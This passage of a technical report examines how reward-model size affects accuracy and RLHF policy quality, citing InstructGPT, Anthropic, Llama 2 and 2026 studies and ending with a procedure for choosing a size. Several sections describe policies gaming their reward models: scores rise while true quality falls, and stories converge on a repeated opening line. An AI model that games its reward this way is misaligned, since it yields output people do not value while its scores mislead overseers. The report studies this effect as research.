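- Skywork's 8-billion model was built on Llama and its 27-billion one on Gemma, a Google family, so the two differ in much more than size. In the next version of both, the larger model was ahead by 2.1 points on Skywork's seven-benchmark average. It was also about 3 points ahead on the Chinese human rankings of Wen and colleagues.

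Comparing reward models from different projects is even less useful for judging the effect of size. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to different preferences, includes a general language model with 235 billion parameters that was only prompted to judge. It scored 69.8% on pairs, only 3 points more than a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 70.0%.

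Training method can affect accuracy as much as model size does. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 judges on pairs of short stories, using labels from a larger model that had learned from Reddit votes. A 4-billion-parameter judge matched those labels 64.7% of the time when trained to copy a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% when trained by reinforcement learning. This 18.5-point difference is more than the Qwen3 reward models gained between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on any of Skywork's seven tests.

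### When held-out accuracy and benchmarks disagree

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, larger training sets usually raised accuracy on held-out data from the same source, but on most RewardBench tasks they made no difference or lowered the score. Relevance to the task mattered more than quantity, and in one case 10,000 examples from the safety set beat 140,000 of Anthropic's.

Extra parameters seem to carry over better to unfamiliar data. *SoliReward* (2025) tested reward models for generated video with 1, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Going from 1 to 8 billion raised accuracy by up to 5.0 points on videos unlike the training data, or about 1.7 per doubling, but only modestly on familiar ones. Going from 8 to 14 billion added little, and the gap between good and bad videos' scores shrank on the unfamiliar data, which may be a sign of overfitting. Video is very different from text, but the result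 suggests that testing on held-out pairs from the training source can understate the benefit of a larger model.

Benchmarks can also rank training sets in the wrong order for a particular team's needs. In the Chinese project, the filtered GPT-4o comparisons gave a higher RewardBench score than the human ones (91.7% versus 89.7%) but lower accuracy on human rankings of responses to public prompts. Skywork's researchers similarly found, across 31 open reward models, that raising RewardBench scores from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on other tests.

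### Which early findings hold up

The finding that larger reward models are usually better has held up well. The Skywork and RM-R1 tables allow 47 comparisons between a model and the next size up on the same benchmark, and the larger model scored higher in 46 of them. The exception was Qwen3 on JudgeBench, between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These comparisons are not independent, because the same models appear on several benchmarks, but they cover four sets of models and two quite different ways of judging.

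No particular slope has held up in the same way. Even on tests of human choices, the gain per doubling of parameters ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 points. OpenAI's figure of 1.8 points on summaries has the best support, because Huang and colleagues got a similar result using different models and the same comparisons. It is a reasonable guess for short summaries, but is weak evidence about chat or long answers.

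The later studies don't show whether adding parameters or adding comparisons helps more, because none of them reports both gains for one model family on the same test. They therefore can't be used to check the early estimates of how many added comparisons match a given increase in parameters. A team can measure both gains on its own data fairly cheaply. Training Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on a quarter, half and all of 16,000 comparisons, with 1,000 tokens per response, would take nine runs and cost about $4 at $2 per 10¹⁸ operations. Trying ten learning rates with five seeds each would bring the total to about $210, though real hardware would probably cost more.

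## Choosing the size of a reward model for training a policy

A gain of 1 or 2 points in reward model accuracy may or may not lead to a better policy. The teams that ran the early sweeps faced this question when they picked reward models for their own policies, as did the developers of InstructGPT and Llama 2.

### The sizes that teams chose

| Project | Policy sizes | Reward model size | Reason given for the size | Accuracy curve cited as a reason |
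| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarization, 2020 | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Same as the policy | None | No |
| WebGPT, 2021 | 760 million, 13 and 175 billion | Same as the policy | None for matching the two | No |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | 6 billion | Stability, cost and equally strong policies | No |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | 13 million to 52 billion | Mostly 52 billion | None | No |
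| Llama 2, 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | Probably up to 70 billion | Shared knowledge with the chat model | No |

All of these teams except InstructGPT's published accuracy at several reward model sizes, but none cites those results as its reason for choosing a size. The results may have influenced the companies' decisions without anyone writing it down.

Stiennon and colleagues made the reward model, the policy and the value network the same size. They tested reward models with up to 13 billion parameters. Based on the trend across sizes, the 13-billion model would have been about 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the 6.7-billion one, but they did not train a policy against it. The compute required is a likely reason, since reinforcement learning at 6.7 billion already took about 320 GPU-days.

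Matching the sizes also makes the results harder to interpret. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, and the larger policy's about 70% of the time. Because the larger policy was also trained with a larger reward model, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each.

Nakano and colleagues also scaled the reward model and the policy together. They looked for the best use of a fixed amount of computation per question but did not report pairing a small reward model with a large policy. A 13-billion-parameter reward model might therefore have worked nearly as well as a larger one for the 175-billion-parameter policy.

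A smaller reward model would have saved little compute in WebGPT's training. The policy could take up to 100 browsing actions before it answered and processed a new summary of the current page for each one, while the reward model processed each finished answer only once.

### Why InstructGPT used 6 billion parameters

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT policies of three sizes against a single 6-billion-parameter reward model. They give more reasons for their choice than the other teams do, and most concern a part of reinforcement learning that accuracy curves don't measure.

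InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps towards responses with higher rewards. The reward model scores only complete responses, so PPO uses a value function to estimate the final score from the text so far.

Suppose the value function predicts a final score of 0.4 and the response scores 1.0. The score is 0.6 above the prediction, so PPO raises the probability of the choices that led to it. If the value function had predicted 1.2, the same score would be 0.2 below the prediction, and PPO would lower the probability of those choices. Poor predictions therefore make training noisier and can push the policy in the wrong direction.

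OpenAI initialized the value function with the reward model's weights, as in the summarization project, so problems in training the reward model could carry over to the value function.

Ouyang and colleagues write that reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable, which made them less suitable as starting points for the value function. They would also have greatly increased the computation PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and produced equally strong policies. Using the same reward model for all policies also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

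For each token, the policy takes about 10 operations per parameter: 2 to generate the token, 2 to run the original policy so that the penalty for drifting from it can be computed, and 6 for one training pass. The reward model takes 2, and the value function takes 8 because it both makes predictions and is trained. The table gives rough totals in billions of operations per token, excluding the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into this stage.

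| Policy | 6-billion reward model and value function | 175-billion reward model and value function | 175-billion reward model, 6-billion value function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion | 73 | 1,763 | 411 |
| 6 billion | 120 | 1,810 | 458 |
| 175 billion | 1,810 | 3,500 | 2,148 |

Using a reward model and value function with 175 billion parameters each, instead of 6 billion, would have nearly doubled the computation needed to train the 175-billion-parameter policy. It would have multiplied the computation by 15 for the 6-billion policy and by 24 for the 1.3-billion one. Memory would also have been a problem. In a typical setup with the optimizer OpenAI used, a model in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes for a value function with 175 billion parameters and about 0.1 terabytes for one with 6 billion.

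The last column shows a compromise that Ouyang and colleagues do not report trying. PPO does not require the value function to be the same size as the reward model, so a team could score responses with a large reward model and start the value function from a smaller one trained on the same comparisons. For the largest policy, this would add only 19% to the computation. The value function would also no longer start from an unstable large reward model. The large model's scores could still be poor, so the team would have to check them separately.

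The claim that the policies were equally strong matters most for choosing a size, but it is the hardest to assess because Ouyang and colleagues give no figures for it and do not say which policies they compared or who judged them. Going from 6 to 175 billion parameters is 4.9 doublings, which would add about 1.9 points of accuracy at WebGPT's slope and 8.8 at the summarization slope. If the true gain was near 1.9 points, it makes sense that the policies seemed equally strong.

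Training with the 6-billion-parameter reward model improved a policy 29 times its size. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter policy's responses after PPO to those of the same model trained only to imitate demonstrations. So a reward model can be useful even if it is smaller than its policy, though a larger one might have helped more.

OpenAI had used a 175-billion-parameter reward model in WebGPT a few months earlier, but mainly to pick the best of several answers, which requires no value function. A team that plans to use its reward model only for this purpose can therefore give less weight to OpenAI's reasons for choosing 6 billion parameters.

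### Anthropic's and Meta's choices

By contrast, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used their largest preference models, with 52 billion parameters, to train their largest policies and to filter responses during data collection. They do not connect this choice to their accuracy formula, which would have given it only modest support because it predicts a gain of about 1 point from 13 to 52 billion parameters.

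Filtering also added delays and labor costs that a count of operations does not include. When Anthropic's interface sampled 16 responses and showed only the best, crowdworkers had to wait for complete responses. They told Anthropic that these conversations were slower, and Anthropic raised their pay.

Meta trained Llama 2's reward models starting from versions of the chat model, so that both would contain the same information. Otherwise, Meta reasoned, the reward model might give high scores to made-up statements. Meta probably used reward models as large as 70 billion parameters, since its settings for reward model training include a separate learning rate for that size.

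Meta's argument about the starting point also applies to size. Smaller language models generally store fewer facts, so a 7-billion-parameter reward model would be more likely to fail to detect a false claim by a 70-billion-parameter chat model, even if both came from the same family. A sweep of reward model sizes on everyday comparisons could understate this problem, because annotators also miss many false claims.

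Meta could also spread the compute for a large reward model over several policies. It sampled responses only from the 70-billion-parameter chat model, filtered them, and trained the smaller chat models on those it kept. At each stage, it scored responses with its best reward model at the time, so accuracy probably mattered when it chose among reward models. But the reason it published for training the smaller models this way was to pass on the larger model's knowledge.

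### Larger preference models were more robust in Anthropic's tests

A reward model that does well on held-out comparisons can still fail during policy training. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike any in the comparisons, and training favors those the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues saw this with an earlier version of their reward model. A little training against it improved the summaries, but with much more training people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

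Bai and colleagues tested whether larger preference models are harder for a policy to exploit. They split their static dataset, about 140,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, in half and trained preference models on each half. They trained policies against a preference model from the first half and scored the responses with preference models from the second. If the first model's score rises while the second's does not, the policy has probably learned to produce responses that the first model scores too highly.

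In one experiment, policies of all seven sizes trained against a preference model with 52 billion parameters. In the other, each policy trained against a preference model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes then scored every policy, giving 49 combinations of policy and test model in each experiment.

In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the preference models used for training and testing gave similar scores early in training, but the training model's scores later became higher. In the run the paper shows in most detail, the two agreed until about 150,000 training samples. Policies trained against smaller preference models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model. Bai and colleagues conclude that larger preference models are more robust.

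The design isolates size well because a small policy appears in both experiments, once with a small preference model and once with a large one. But Bai and colleagues warn that the results are not conclusive, since preference models from both halves may share the same failures. For example, if crowdworkers liked confident answers with broken links, both models would learn that preference, and the test would not detect it.

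The choice of test model may also make the large preference models look more robust than they are. A 52-billion-parameter training model has the same size and pretraining as the 52-billion-parameter test model, so the two probably share more mistakes than a small model and a large one do. Human judges would show whether this affected the results, but Anthropic used a test model partly because new human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect.

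Bai and colleagues' other evidence is that larger test models separated good policies from bad ones more clearly. After 200,000 training samples, the difference in score between large and small policies grew with the size of the test model. They subtracted each model's average score, which removes differences in level but not in spread, so a larger model might give wider score gaps only because it is more confident. If its confidence is justified, that is a real advantage, and Anthropic's models were well calibrated on ordinary helpfulness data. They were less reliable on high-scoring responses, the ones that matter late in training.

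Two details limit how far the result applies. The experiments capped responses at 32 tokens, compared with 128 in Anthropic's other runs, so a policy had little room to gain reward by writing more. Some runs also became unstable and ended early, more often with smaller models. Bai and colleagues suspect this happened because 52-billion-parameter models wrote the responses in the comparison data, so the preference models had been trained on few responses like those of a small policy.

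These results and OpenAI's report that 6-billion-parameter reward models produced policies as strong as those from larger reward models could both be right if robustness improves a lot up to a few billion parameters and more slowly after that. Anthropic's matched preference models went down to 13 million parameters, far below anything OpenAI considered for InstructGPT. Neither team published the numbers needed to check this explanation.

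### What a larger reward model adds to the policy

Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model in place of human judges, found that policies trained against larger reward models reached a higher peak in quality before declining. Estimates of the size of this benefit differ among studies that used other tasks and measures.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) used reward models built on GPT-2 to choose among a chatbot's replies. Conversations became longer, which suggests that even a fairly small reward model can help. The test had the strength of measuring what users did, but people may keep talking for reasons other than the quality of the replies. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that larger reward models brought only modest gains in policy training.

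Raychev and colleagues found much larger effects in their October 2026 study. They trained policies with their Qwen3 story judges, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each writing prompt, the policy produced two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. If the verdicts cancelled out, they dropped the pair. Otherwise, training made the preferred story more likely and the other less likely. This method, called online direct preference optimization, needs no value function.

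The researchers measured quality with the 32-billion-parameter judge that had labeled the smaller judges' training pairs. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They converted its choices into Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The table shows the average rating of the five best versions of a 4-billion-parameter policy during training:

| Size of the judge | Judge that answers directly | Judge that reasons first |
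| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 1,467 | About 1,326 |
| 8 billion | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 14 billion | 1,630 | 1,437 |

With judges that answered directly, increasing the judge's size from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the policy's rating by 163 points, which means the 32-billion-parameter judge would be expected to prefer the better policy's stories about 72% of the time. The rating kept rising as the judge grew well beyond the size of the policy, so a reward model the same size as the policy would have produced a considerably worse policy.

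With judges that reasoned first, the 14-billion-parameter judge produced a policy 51 points worse than the 8-billion one did, which means its stories would win about 43% of the time. This difference could easily be chance, because Raychev and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Their 95% ranges for the differences between the two kinds of judge also extend roughly 50 to 60 points in either direction at these sizes, without counting variation between training runs. Still, a team can't assume that the next size up will produce a better policy.

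In a line fitted to all 16 configurations, doubling the judge's size adds 136 points if the judge answers directly and 116 if it reasons first. Doubling the policy's size adds 176 and 119 points, respectively. Because the line has six coefficients for only 16 data points, these figures describe this set of runs but are a weak basis for predicting others.

A larger reward model requires more computation only during training, because users run only the policy afterward. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a 14-billion-parameter reward model scored 1,630, almost as high as the 1,645 of an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. The larger policy would take about twice as much computation for every story it writes. A developer that expects heavy use may therefore do well to put more of its budget into the reward model.

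Accuracy on held-out stories was a poor guide to which kind of judge to use. The judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size, but the ones that answered directly produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Within a single training run, too, a 4-billion-parameter judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

A policy can get worse while its judge's ratings of it rise. In one run, between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned before judging, rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the 32-billion-parameter judge fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions can be compared.

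These results depend heavily on the 32-billion-parameter judge, which comes from the same model family as the others and answers directly. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger judge to compare the two kinds of training, policies trained by direct-answer judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. That follow-up did not test the effect of judge size, and no people rated the stories.

In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. A judge that sees only two stories at a time cannot detect this flaw, however large the judge is. Some of the gain of 136 points per doubling may therefore reflect skill at satisfying this kind of judge, which readers would not value.

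### A procedure for choosing the size

The evidence is too mixed to recommend one size, or one ratio of reward model to policy. A team can make a reasonable choice in five steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Run a pilot sweep on the team's own comparisons. Three model sizes and three amounts of data are enough for a first estimate of both gains per doubling. The held-out comparisons should come from prompts that do not appear in training, and they should include responses from the newest policy available, which are usually the hardest to rank.

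2. Work out the exchange rate and attach prices to it. The cost of a larger reward model depends on how the team will use it. PPO with a value function of the same size takes about five times as much computation per token as filtering, so a size that makes sense for filtering may be too expensive for PPO. If more comparisons are the cheaper way to gain accuracy, the team should collect those first and repeat the sweep.

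3. Estimate the accuracy ceiling by having two more people label about 500 of the held-out pairs. At ten minutes each, these 1,000 labels would take 167 hours. If the smaller reward model is already within 2 or 3 points of the ceiling, a larger one can add little measurable accuracy. It could still be more robust, so a team that plans long policy training should go on to the last step anyway.

4. Check stability at the two most promising sizes. The team can train each one at its planned learning rate, at half that rate and at one and a half times that rate, with three random seeds each. OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model performed about equally well when its learning rate changed by up to 50%. If accuracy at the larger size varies between runs by more than the gain the team hopes for, the smaller size is safer. For PPO, the team should also check how well the value function predicts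 final scores at the start of training.

5. Train a small policy twice, once against each reward model, with everything else the same. The two reward models should be at least two doublings apart, or the difference may be too small to see. A third reward model, trained on comparisons that neither of the others used, can track both runs cheaply. People should then compare the best version of each policy.

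The last step needs more human judgements than a team might expect. A team needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one policy 55% of the time, which takes 130 hours at ten minutes each. About 200 comparisons are enough if the true preference is 60%. With only 80 comparisons, as in the follow-up by Raychev and colleagues, a result of 52.5% is compatible with a true preference anywhere from 42% to 63%.

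To save computation, the team should run the test with a small policy but train it for as long as the final run. In Anthropic's experiment, the two preference models' scores agreed for the first 150,000 samples, so a test that stopped at 50,000 would not have revealed the problem. Even a full-length test may not reveal it if the final policy is much larger. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies with a judge that reasoned before giving its judgment, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, but the 8-billion-parameter one peaked around step 130 and then declined.

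If people show no clear preference between the two policies, the smaller reward model is the better choice, and the team can spend the money saved on comparisons of the final policy's responses. If people prefer the policy trained against the larger reward model, the team can weigh that preference against the cost of the full run. When the policy test and the accuracy curve favor different sizes, the team should usually follow the policy test, because it measures the quality of the policy they are paying to train.
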